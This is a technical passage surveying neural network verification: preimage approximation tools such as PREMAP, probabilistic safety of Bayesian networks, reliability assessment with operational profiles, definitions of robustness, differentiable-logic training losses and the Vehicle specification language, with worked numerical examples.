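A program can prove most of this with the linear bounds from the previous section. On this interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, so the margin is at least

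0.9 − (x + 1)/2 = 0.4 − x/2.

This is positive for every x below 0.8, so the program has proved that at least 90% of the interval gets label A. If it splits the problem at x = 0, the margin is exactly 0.9 on the left and 0.9 − x on the right, and the proved share rises to 95%, the true share. The program could therefore prove a requirement of 92% only after the split.

The Oxford tool PREMAP does this for larger networks. It splits the region, computes linear bounds in each part, and collects the inputs for which the bounds guarantee the right output. In one published example, at least 90% of the region had to get the right output, and PREMAP proved this for 94.3%. The other 5.7% may contain inputs that get wrong outputs. PREMAP can also compute an outer approximation of the preimage. Inputs outside it are certain to get a wrong output, while inputs between the two approximations remain undecided.

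PREMAP provides a proof for every region it collects, but usually not for the percentages. The volume of a complicated shape in many dimensions is hard to measure, so the program draws random points and counts how many fall inside. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, point out that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems believed to be harder than NP-complete ones. They also note that PREMAP has no theoretical bound on the work needed to reach a given coverage.

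The tool RF-ProVe relies on random sampling instead of proof. It uses decision trees to propose boxes of inputs that look safe, then tests n random points in each box and keeps the box only if all of them pass. If n is at least ln δ / ln R, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box is safe. For 99% safety with 99.9% confidence, 688 points are enough, no matter how many input dimensions the network has. But up to 1% of an accepted box can be unsafe even when the statistical claim is true, whereas PREMAP's regions contain no unsafe inputs.

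### PREMAP2 and patches on traffic signs

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a faster version, PREMAP2. It chooses more carefully which ReLU to split, estimating how much error each relaxation adds to the final bound. It also draws new random points when part of the region has too few left, and puts confidence intervals on its volume estimates. With 2,000 points, these intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

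The main test was a patch attack, such as a sticker covering part of a traffic sign. Björklund and colleagues let every pixel in a small rectangle, from 3 by 3 up to 6 by 6 pixels, take any colour, and left the rest of the 32 by 32 image unchanged. A run succeeded if, within ten minutes, the proved regions covered at least 90% of the patches that keep the right label. Because this measure excludes patches that change the label, a successful run may prove less than 90% of all patches. If 99% of patches keep the label, for example, it may prove only 89.1%.

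| Tool | Fully connected: succeeded | Fully connected: average time | Convolutional: succeeded | Convolutional: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP2 | 85% | 109 s | 70% | 204 s |
| PREMAP | 50% | 310 s | 36% | 392 s |
| ProbSpec | 29% | 396 s | 13% | 488 s |

ProbSpec, from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, splits inputs rather than ReLUs, so it is poorly suited to images.

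Björklund and colleagues describe a threefold improvement on the harder patches and at least a tenfold speedup on control tasks. Their detailed results are good but less uniform. On the harder patches, the success rate rose from 32% to 79% (about 2.5 times) for the fully connected network and from 30% to 68% (about 2.3 times) for the convolutional one. For inner approximations on five small controllers, PREMAP2 was four to five times faster on two and at least 20 times faster on two others. Neither version reached its target on the fifth within the time limit.

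A large share of patches can also leave out the realistic ones. A 6 by 6 colour patch has 108 values, and a patch with random values looks like coloured noise. Patches in which all 108 values are in the brighter half of their range make up 2⁻¹⁰⁸ of the total, or about 3 × 10⁻³³. A network could therefore misread a sign under every one of these bright patches and still be right for more than 99.999% of patches. PREMAP2 lets the user weight some inputs more than others, and Björklund and colleagues use this to favour patches that match the brightness of the photograph. The resulting share is more realistic, but it depends on the chosen weights.

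### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Training starts from a broad distribution and narrows it using the data, and the result is called the posterior. Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, asked how likely a network drawn from the posterior is to be safe on a whole region. For a region T and a set S of acceptable outputs, they define

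P_safe = Prob over weights w [ f_w(x) is in S for every x in T ],

where f_w is the network with weights w. The chance is only in the weights. A draw counts as safe only if every input in T gets an acceptable output, so a probability of 0.97 does not mean that 97% of inputs are safe.

Summing this probability over every possible set of weights is infeasible, so the Oxford method looks for provably safe boxes of weights. It draws weights from the posterior and puts a box around each draw. It then computes output bounds as an ordinary verifier would, but lets the weights vary as well as the inputs. If the bounds stay within S, every network in the box is safe on the whole region. If the safe boxes don't overlap, their posterior probabilities add up to a lower bound on P_safe.

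The one-ReLU classifier becomes Bayesian if its margin is b − w × ReLU(x) with uncertain b and w. In this example, b and w are independent and normally distributed, with means of 1.3 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 each. In the box where b is between 1.1 and 1.5 and w is between 0.6 and 1.0, the lowest margin for any x from −1 to 1 is 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.1, so the whole box is safe. Each weight falls within its range with probability 0.954, so the box has probability 0.911.

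The true value of P_safe here is about 0.9998, so the bound is valid but loose. Adding a second box, with w between 0.4 and 0.6, raises the bound to 0.933. Widening the first box to three standard deviations instead makes the proof fail, because the lowest margin becomes 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1.

A wider box of weights contains more of the posterior probability but loosens the bounds on the network's output, and this conflict gets worse as networks grow. If 100 independent weights must each stay within two standard deviations of their means, the box has a probability of less than 1%. For a box over a million weights to have a probability of 95%, each range must extend about 5.5 standard deviations in both directions. The output bounds then remain useful only if the posterior is very narrow or the region of inputs is small. Wicker and colleagues nevertheless obtained useful bounds for Bayesian networks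 with millions of weights, and applied the method to a regression task, aircraft collision avoidance and handwritten digits.

Even a tight bound on the probability of safety, P_safe, applies only to a single draw of the weights, while many users of Bayesian networks average the outputs of several draws before deciding on a label. P_safe also depends on the posterior, which is normally an approximation. If training has made the weights look more certain than the data justify, P_safe can be misleadingly high.

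### How often a classifier fails in use

None of these measures takes account of which inputs a system will actually meet. Reliability engineers describe this with an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues at Liverpool combined it with local robustness in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each one: the probability pᵢ that an input in use comes from cell i, and the share λᵢ of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

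λ = p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + p₃λ₃ + …

Take a classifier with just three cells:

| Cell | Probability of use | Failure rate within the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Less common | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0132 |

The network misclassifies 1.32% of inputs, and about three quarters of these errors come from a cell that contains only one in 20 inputs. Removing every error from the common cell would lower the overall rate only to 1.25%. Halving the failure rate in the rare cell would lower it to 0.82%, so more training data would help most there.

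This calculation can use proofs. If a verifier certifies that a whole cell gets the correct label, that cell's failure rate is 0. If PREMAP proves that 94.3% of a cell is safe, the failure rate is at most 0.057, assuming that inputs are spread evenly within the cell. Without a proof, an assessor can test random inputs from the cell. To claim a failure rate below 0.0001 with 95% confidence, the assessor needs about 30,000 such inputs without a failure.

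The profile is often harder to estimate than the failure rates. Suppose an assessor records 100 inputs in use. About five should fall in the rare cell, but there is a 12% chance that two or fewer do. If two do, the assessor might set the probabilities to 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02 and calculate a total failure rate of 0.0072, little more than half the true figure. The profile can also change after the assessment. If a robot moves to a place where the rare cell makes up 10% of inputs and the common one 65%, the failure rate rises to 0.023 even though the network is the same.

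Each cell must also be small enough that all its inputs share one true label. Images would need far too many cells, as with DeepGame's grid. An assessor therefore has to sample cells or describe each image with far fewer numbers than it has pixels, and both add uncertainty that the simple sum doesn't include.

### From a failure rate to a safety argument

Regulators and customers rarely accept a number by itself. In industries such as aviation and rail, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built templates for such arguments around the Liverpool model. They derive a requirement for the classifier from a safety target for the whole system, then use the estimated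 failure rate as evidence that the classifier meets it. Their case studies include simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

Suppose the requirement in the three-cell example is that the classifier mislabel at most 2% of inputs. The estimate of 1.32% meets it, but a reviewer still needs evidence that

- the recorded inputs represent the place where the system will work;
- every cell has a single correct label;
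- the failure rates, with their statistical uncertainty, still give a total below 2%;
- the network in the product is the one that the developer assessed.

The argument also has to connect wrong labels to harm. At ten images a second, an error rate of 1.32% means about 475 wrong labels an hour. Most of these may be harmless if the system waits for several consecutive images to agree. But errors on consecutive images are rarely independent, since the same glare or dirt affects all of them, so multiplying the error rates would make the system look much safer than it is.

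Sun and colleagues hoped that their coverage criteria would contribute to safety cases, and *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) considers structural criteria relatively likely to enter certification because they resemble established software metrics. Given Chen and colleagues' results, a coverage score could support a claim that the tests were varied, but it would only weakly support a claim about the failure rate.

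### When somebody chooses the inputs

The 1.32% figure in the three-cell example describes accidental failures and is almost no guide to failures under attack, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs from the operational profile. Random inputs from the rare cell alone would fail 20% of the time, and an attacker who can search for failures could submit only inputs that fail. The common cell is vulnerable too, because with a failure rate of 0.001 it also contains some of these inputs.

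Proportions have the same weakness. An attacker who measures the one-ReLU classifier's margin as 0.9 at input 0 and 0.4 at input 0.5 can work out that it will reach zero at 0.9, even though 95% of the interval is safe. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between random noise and chosen changes. PREMAP's proved regions remain useful against an attacker, though, because no input inside them can fail. For a controller with only a few inputs, software could check whether each new input lies in a proved region and switch to a simpler backup controller if it doesn't.

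Test coverage offers no comparable protection, since untested inputs may still be unsafe. The Bayesian measure offers more, because a safe draw of weights is safe for every input in the region, including the one an attacker would choose. But an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If P_safe is 0.98 and the system draws new weights for each query, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 draws is unsafe. If the system draws its weights once and keeps them, the chance that they are unsafe stays at 2% however many times the attacker tries.

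In the Liverpool model, only a certified cell keeps a failure rate of 0 under every profile. In the example, certifying the common and less common cells would lower the failure rate in ordinary use from 1.32% to 1%. An attacker could still make the classifier fail every time with inputs from the rare cell. A safety case that covers attacks would therefore also need a certificate for that cell, or evidence that attackers cannot supply inputs from it.

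## Competing definitions of robustness and training networks to satisfy them

A robustness certificate in a safety case is only as useful as the property it covers, and researchers use "robust" to mean different properties. In *Property-driven Training* (2021), Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues, most of them at Heriot-Watt, classified the definitions in use and showed that popular training methods optimise for different ones. A 2022 version, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, added tests with Marabou, a verifier by Katz and colleagues.

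### Four definitions

Let x̂ be an input with correct label c, and let f(x) be the list of the network's outputs for x. Each definition sets a condition for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε:

- Classification robustness: argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ = c
- Strong classification robustness: f(x)_c ≥ η
- Standard robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖

Classification robustness is another name for local robustness. Strong classification robustness requires the correct label's output to stay at or above a threshold η. Standard robustness limits how much the outputs can change, and Lipschitz robustness limits that change in proportion to the change in the input. Standard and Lipschitz robustness also apply to networks without labels, such as controllers.

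In the 2021 paper, the last two conditions use the training label y in place of f(x̂). This makes Lipschitz robustness too strict, because the right-hand side is 0 at x = x̂ and the network would have to reproduce y exactly. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses f(x̂) in its definition of standard robustness.

### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, since ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lε. The converse is false. For example, the one-input network f(x) = 50·ReLU(x) − 50·ReLU(x − 0.001) rises from 0 to 0.05 between x = 0 and x = 0.001 and is flat elsewhere. Within ε = 0.1 of x̂ = 0, the output never changes by more than 0.05, so standard robustness holds with δ = 0.05. Lipschitz robustness with the matching constant L = δ/ε = 0.5 fails, because it allows a change of only 0.0005 at x = 0.001,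 where the output has changed by 0.05.

Any input that breaks standard robustness also breaks Lipschitz robustness, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) uses this relation for a drone's controller. But it sets δ to L/ε instead of Lε. With ε = 0.1, that allows an output change 100 times as large, so a network could pass the standard check and still be far from Lipschitz robust.

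Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and the threshold η is above 0.5, because no other label can then have a higher probability than the correct one. The implication fails with η = 0.4. If the first label is correct, the outputs (0.42, 0.45, 0.13) meet the threshold, but the network chooses the second label. The implication also fails if the outputs are raw scores. With a threshold of 0.52, a score of 0.6 for the correct label is high enough, but the network chooses another label if that one scores 5.

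Standard and classification robustness do not imply each other. Suppose a network's outputs are (0.52, 0.48) and each can shift by up to 0.05. Standard robustness with δ = 0.05 holds, but the outputs can become (0.47, 0.53), which changes the label. If the correct label's output instead falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the label does not change, but standard robustness fails for any δ below 0.48.

Casadio and colleagues argue that standard robustness is the better criterion in such cases. In their example, a network is 51% sure that an unclear digit is a 7. If a small perturbation raises this to 91%, the network is at fault, but classification robustness permits the change because the label stays the same. A fall to 49% is a reasonable response, yet it violates classification robustness because the label changes. Their argument is convincing if the rest of the system uses the confidence. If a car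 decides whether to brake from the label alone, the change of label at 49% is more serious than the rise to 91%.

The margin, which is the gap between the two largest outputs, connects the two definitions. If no output can move by more than δ, the margin can shrink by at most 2δ, so the label cannot change when the margin is above 2δ. With δ = 0.05, the label is safe for outputs of (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is 0.2, but it might change for (0.52, 0.48), where the margin is 0.04.

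Some researchers build networks around the Lipschitz version of this rule, and these networks do not need a separate verifier. DeepGame also uses the Lipschitz version to find a distance within which the label cannot change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), which reviews ten years of such networks, calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return a non-zero radius for a given input.

### Training points that are too close together

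Classification robustness cannot hold at two training points with different labels if they are less than 2ε apart, because their midpoint is within ε of both and would need both labels. For example, a classifier might take a single number and be trained on data where 0.30 is labelled A and 0.45 is labelled B. If ε is 0.1, then 0.375 would have to be classified as both A and B.

Standard robustness does not have this problem here. If the probability of B rises linearly from 0.45 at the first point to 0.55 at the second, both points get the right label, and the probability changes by less than 0.07 within 0.1 of either point.

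Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend avoiding both classification definitions, although they accept that the points in most datasets lie far enough from the boundaries between labels. They also note that a developer can reasonably want standard or Lipschitz robustness at every possible input, but not classification robustness, which would fail at every boundary.

Lipschitz robustness is the hardest of the four to interpret, because few people could say what it means for output probabilities to change at most twice as much as the image. Classification robustness is the easiest, because ε is its only parameter.

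### What each training method aims at

Ordinary training does little for any of these properties. According to Casadio and colleagues, one digit classifier with 99% accuracy was not robust around a single image in its dataset. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which for one image is −log of the probability that the network gives the correct label. This loss is 0.65 at a probability of 0.52 and 0.01 at 0.99, and it takes no account of nearby images. The researchers match four remedies to the definitions:

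| Method | What it does | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Adds altered copies of images with the same label | Classification |
| Adversarial training | Minimises the loss at the worst altered image an attack can find | Standard |
| Lipschitz training | Keeps the weights within limits that give a small L | Lipschitz |
| Logical loss | Adds a penalty for breaking a stated formula | Standard, Lipschitz or strong classification |

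Adversarial training usually generates its attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated FGSM-like steps while staying inside the perturbation region.

Adversarial training corresponds only loosely to standard robustness, and only if the training loss is used as the distance between the outputs and the correct label. If that loss is cross-entropy, keeping it below δ means the correct label's probability stays above e^(−δ), which is strong classification robustness. For instance, δ = 0.65 corresponds to a probability threshold of η = 0.52.

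### The Edinburgh case study

The group compared these methods on two datasets, each with ten classes. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing, and a reduced set of German traffic signs had 12,660 training and 4,170 test images. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, or 30 for the tests with Marabou. The group used L∞ distances and set ε = 0.1, δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52.

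| Training | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Augmentation, random changes | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation, FGSM changes | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Logical loss, standard | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Logical loss, strong classification | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Logical loss, Lipschitz | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Adversarial training made the networks much harder to attack, but it lowered accuracy on traffic signs by almost nine points. Data augmentation improved accuracy but made these small networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. It made a larger network harder to attack, though less so than the other methods did.

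Networks trained with the Lipschitz loss did best on average across all the attacks, and training for Lipschitz robustness also helped Marabou to prove standard robustness. The group therefore recommended training for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger property, even when the aim is to verify standard robustness. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, Lipschitz robustness limits output changes to 1, while the standard condition allowed 10. The Lipschitz networks' target was thus at least ten times stricter, which could explain much of their advantage.

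Training for strong classification robustness improved classification robustness only slightly, an effect about a tenth as large. This may be because the networks returned raw scores between −100 and 100, as Marabou could not handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. A threshold of 0.52 is very low on that scale, and the proof that strong classification robustness implies the ordinary version no longer applies. The 2021 paper called the strong version "approximate" classification robustness, which is a better name for it. On raw scores, a proof of standard robustness with δ = 10 also guarantees that the label stays the same only if the margin between the top two scores is above 20.

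### Turning a formula into a loss

A differentiable logic translates a logical specification into a number that training can reduce. Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced one of the best known. In DL2, a value of 0 means that the formula is true, and larger values mean that it is further from true:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the sum of their values
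- "A or B" becomes the product of their values

Suppose a classifier outputs three scores, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the first label is correct. The formula "y₂ ≤ y₁ and y₃ ≤ y₁" then means that the network chooses the right label, apart from ties. This formula avoids argmax, which jumps from one label to another and so provides no useful gradient for training.

If the scores are (2, 3, 2.5), the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Its gradient is −2 for y₁ and 1 for each of the others, so raising the first score and lowering the other two reduces the loss. Real training adjusts the weights, but one can follow the idea by adjusting the scores directly in steps of 0.1 times the gradient:

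| Step | Scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 3.0, 2.5) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (2.2, 2.9, 2.4) | 0.9 |
| 2 | (2.4, 2.8, 2.3) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.7, 2.3) | 0.2 |
| 4 | (2.6, 2.6, 2.3) | 0.0 |

Training can then stop, even though the first two scores are tied and the slightest change to the image could flip the label.

Robustness also requires the formula to hold for every x in the region. Training approximates this by using an attack to search for the x with the highest loss, then changing the network's weights to reduce the loss there. The total loss is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and the logical loss, with coefficients of 1 and 0.2 in the Edinburgh case study.

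### Fuzzy logics and their gradients

Logicians have studied degrees of truth for about a century. In fuzzy logics, truth ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and each logic has its own formula for "and". The table gives the gradients for a and b at two points. A larger gradient means that training adjusts the network more to satisfy that part of the formula.

| Logic | "a and b" | At a = 0.9, b = 0.4 | At a = 0.2, b = 0.3 |
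|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Product | ab | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Yager, p = 2 | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | 0.16 and 0.99 | 0 and 0 |

Gödel's version provides a training signal only for the part that is further from true. Łukasiewicz's and Yager's provide none when both parts are badly violated, which is when it would be most useful. DL2 weights every violated part equally, regardless of the size of the violation.

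Ślusarz and colleagues put these logics into a common language and compared their properties. The comparison included STL, a version of signal temporal logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas had adapted for training.

| Property | DL2 | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Yager | Product | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow-lifting | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Idempotence | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
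| Associativity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Soundness | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Shadow-lifting means that "A and B" becomes truer whenever either part does. Idempotence means that "A and A" has the same value as A, and associativity means that moving the brackets doesn't change the value. A logic is sound here if every formula with the value "fully true" has a proof in ordinary logic. For Łukasiewicz and Yager, "no" means that the group's method of proof failed and the question stayed open.

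The logics can also undervalue true statements. In the paper's example, Gödel logic gives the false statement "5 ≤ 3" a truth value of 0.75, so its negation gets only 0.25.

Gödel's is the only one of these logics in which "for every x, A and B" always has the same value as "for every x, A, and for every x, B". DL2, for example, adds the penalties for A and B. If A has a penalty of 1 at one input and 0 at another, and B the reverse, the first form has a penalty of 1, the highest total at any single input, and the second has a penalty of 2, the sum of the two highest penalties. Rewriting a specification in a logically equivalent form can therefore change what the network learns.

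No logic can have all of the first three properties in the table. Suppose "and", written ∧, is idempotent and associative. Then a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b. If ∧ also strictly increases in its second argument, equal results require equal second arguments, so a ∧ b = b. The same reasoning applied to the first argument gives a ∧ b = a, so a would have to equal b for every choice of values.

Varnai and Dimarogonas published this result in 2020, but Ślusarz and colleagues found that the original proof failed in their setting, and they left the question open. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues accept the result as proved. They extended their earlier *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) by checking many of the logics' properties in Rocq, the interactive theorem prover formerly called Coq. In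 the process they found errors in how the 2023 work scaled comparisons to values between 0 and 1, and cases missing from the published proof that STL has shadow-lifting.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, give up idempotence and keep the other two properties. In their logic, QLL, lower values are truer and negative values count as true. The comparison "a ≤ b" becomes a − b without a cut-off at 0, and "A and B" becomes

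(1/p) log(e^(pA) + e^(pB)),

which gets closer to the larger of the two values as p increases.

For the scores (2, 3, 2.5), the comparisons have values 1 and 0.5. With p = 5 the combined loss is 1.02, and 92% of the gradient goes to the worse violation and 8% to the other. At the tie where DL2 stopped, the values are 0 and −0.3, but QLL still has a gradient, so training continues and builds a margin.

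The researchers trained small digit classifiers for classification robustness with ε = 0.2. They attacked each network with PGD and then ran Marabou with a 30-second limit per image. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Attack failed | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
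| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

Marabou found counterexamples for more than 99% of the images it checked on the Gödel networks, although these networks had seemed very robust under attack. For each logic, the attack followed the gradients of the same loss used in training. Where those gradients are flat, the attack gets stuck and the network only seems robust. When Flinkow and colleagues attacked the DL2 networks with the QLL loss instead, the share of failed attacks fell from 70.4% to 23.1%.

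Strong classification robustness is a single comparison with no "and", so testing it excludes the handling of "and" as a cause of differences between the logics. With ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the property for 93.4% of images on networks trained with either QLL or STL, and for 24.2% with DL2. The main difference is that DL2's loss stops at 0. However, the networks again returned raw scores, so the 93.4% does not mean that the labels stay the same.

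QLL also did well on a class-hierarchy rule for Fashion-MNIST, under which no small change to an image should make clothing score as footwear or the reverse. Marabou proved that the rule held for 97.4% of images after training with QLL's best setting, and for 31.0% after training with DL2. On photographs of dice, where the network had to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, QLL reached only 14.7%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training. QLL's advantage on digits is large but uncertain, because the 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points between runs. The researchers describe their experiments as purely demonstrative.

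### Why training does not guarantee the property

A network trained this way can still violate the property, for several reasons. The total loss is a weighted sum, so a drop in cross-entropy can offset a rise in the logical loss. With weights of 1 and 0.2, lowering cross-entropy by 0.3 reduces the total as much as lowering the logical loss by 1.5. The attack may miss the worst input in a region, as it did for the Gödel networks. Training also covers only regions around the training images, so the network may behave differently around new ones.

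DL2 has a theorem that its loss is 0 exactly when the formula is true. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, object that training almost never reaches exactly 0, and that the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01. They prove for QLL that e^(−loss) equals the degree to which the specification holds, but only for specifications without "for every x", and robustness specifications need that phrase. Flinkow and colleagues likewise have no bound that would let a developer infer from a low test loss that the property holds.

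Some constraints can be built into the network instead. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) describes recent designs in which a special layer enforces a constraint on every output. Such a layer could stop a network from ever reporting two opposite faces of a die at once, but it could not ensure that the network reports the right faces after a small change to the photograph. The paper itself tests training with logical losses, on digit classification and a regression task.

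Developers who use a logical loss still need a verifier. They train the network, try to prove the property, and train again if the proof fails, a cycle the Edinburgh group calls continuous verification. In the QLL experiments, verification took almost nine days of computing and training took less than four. For the QLL-trained digit classifiers, Marabou still found counterexamples for about 24% of the images and timed out on another 30%.

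## Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do

Local robustness is easy to pass to a verifier because it always has the same form, so the user only has to supply an input, its label and a distance ε. A requirement such as "the car must stay on the road" has no standard form. A developer has to write it as a formula, usually three times: as a loss for training, a query for the verifier and an assumption in a proof about the whole car. Only the developer's judgement ensures that the three versions mean the same thing.

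Vehicle, the Edinburgh group's specification language, generates all three from a single specification. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced the language as a link between verifiers and interactive theorem provers. A later paper, also called *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), set out the theory behind it.

### The embedding gap

A car's designers think in metres, but a network usually works best with inputs scaled to a small range such as 0 to 1. Daggitt and colleagues call the meaningful quantities the problem space and the scaled numbers the input space. An embedding function e converts from the problem space to the input space, and an unembedding function u converts the network's output back into meaningful quantities. If f is the network, the rest of the car's software uses u∘f∘e, which scales the readings, runs the network and converts the result.

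Proof software is divided along the same line. Interactive theorem provers are good for reasoning about roads, wind and time, but they can handle only small networks. By 2025, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred neurons. Verifiers such as Marabou can handle far larger networks, but they work on the raw scaled numbers and cannot be used to reason about wind or about arbitrary code in e and u. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to link proofs about a network's raw numbers to proofs about the quantities those numbers encode.

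### Three lemmas

Let s be the ordinary program around the network, and s(h) that program with some component h plugged in. The developer wants s(u∘f∘e) to have a system property Ψ, such as staying on the road. Daggitt and colleagues add a solution property Φ, which describes the component in meaningful quantities, and a network property Ξ, which describes the network in raw numbers. The proof then needs three lemmas:

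1. For every component h, if Φ(h) holds, then Ψ(s(h)) holds.
2. For every network g, if Ξ(g) holds, then Φ(u∘g∘e) holds.
3. Ξ(f) holds for the actual network f.

By the last lemma, the actual network has the network property. Its scaled version therefore has the solution property, so the car stays on the road.

Lemma 1 does not depend on any particular network, so a person can prove it in a theorem prover by established methods and need not repeat the proof after retraining. Lemma 3 can be left to a verifier. The embedding gap lies in Lemma 2, and Vehicle addresses it by deriving Ξ automatically from Φ, e and u.

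### Keeping a car on the road

The group's main example is a car on a straight road that is 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. It comes from a 1990 verification problem by Boyer, Green and Moore, with a neural network in place of their hand-written controller. The car's position is its distance from the centre line, so it is on the road if that distance is at most 3. At each time step:

- the wind speed changes by at most 1;
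- the car's sideways velocity and the new wind speed are added to its position;
- a sensor reads the new position with an error of at most 0.25;
- the controller takes this reading and the previous one, and its output is added to the sideways velocity.

The wind speed and the velocity can both grow without limit, and the controller receives neither of them. The solution property is that whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

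|output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p₀ and p₁ be the last two positions. The car has just moved by p₁ − p₀, which is its velocity plus the wind speed. In the next step it will move by the same amount again, plus the controller's output c, plus the change in wind d. The next position is therefore

p₂ = p₁ + (p₁ − p₀) + c + d = c + 2p₁ − p₀ + d.

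The controller has only the readings r₀ and r₁, which differ from the positions by errors e₀ and e₁. Substituting p = r − e gives

p₂ = (c + 2r₁ − r₀) − 2e₁ + e₀ + d.

The bracket is smaller than 1.25 by the solution property. The sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind contributes at most 1. The total is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3, half the width of the road.

The rest of the proof is by induction. If the last two positions were on the road, both readings were within 3.25, so the next position is on the road too. The car starts in the centre with no velocity and no wind, so its first position is at most 1 from the centre. It therefore never leaves the road. Tools that track, step by step, all the positions a system could reach usually give guarantees only for a limited time. In most cases the limit is a few hundred steps, as Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues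 (2026) note in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*.

The limit of 1.25 cannot safely be raised. Suppose both readings are 0, but the car has really moved from −0.25 to 0.25. If the controller outputs 1.25 and the wind rises by 1, the next position is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, which is exactly the edge of the road. With a limit of 1.5, the car could end up a quarter of a metre off the road. The starting conditions also matter, because a car that began with a sideways velocity of 5 would be off the road after one step, whatever the controller did.

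A controller doesn't have to be a neural network to pass, since the formula "previous reading − 2 × current reading" makes the expression exactly 0. The 2022 network had more than 20,000 nodes, which Daggitt and colleagues call overkill for such an easy task. They wanted to show that the method could handle a network of that size. Recent work in the theorem prover Coq had dealt with 10 or 20 nodes.

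### The specification and its translation

Slightly condensed, the solution property looks like this in Vehicle:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scale x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

nearRoad x = forall i . -3.25 <= x ! i <= 3.25

steady x =
  -1.25 < controller (scale x) ! 0 + 2 * x ! 0 - x ! 1 < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . nearRoad x => steady x
```

The first declaration gives the network's type, a function from two real numbers to one. The user supplies the file with the weights later, so the same specification works for any candidate network. The expression x ! 0 means the current reading and x ! 1 the previous one, both in metres. The embedding function, here called scale, maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. The last line covers infinitely many pairs of readings.

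Marabou's queries contain only the network's own inputs x₀ and x₁ and its output y. Since a scaled reading x₀ stands for 8x₀ − 4 metres, the expression in the property becomes

y + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4.

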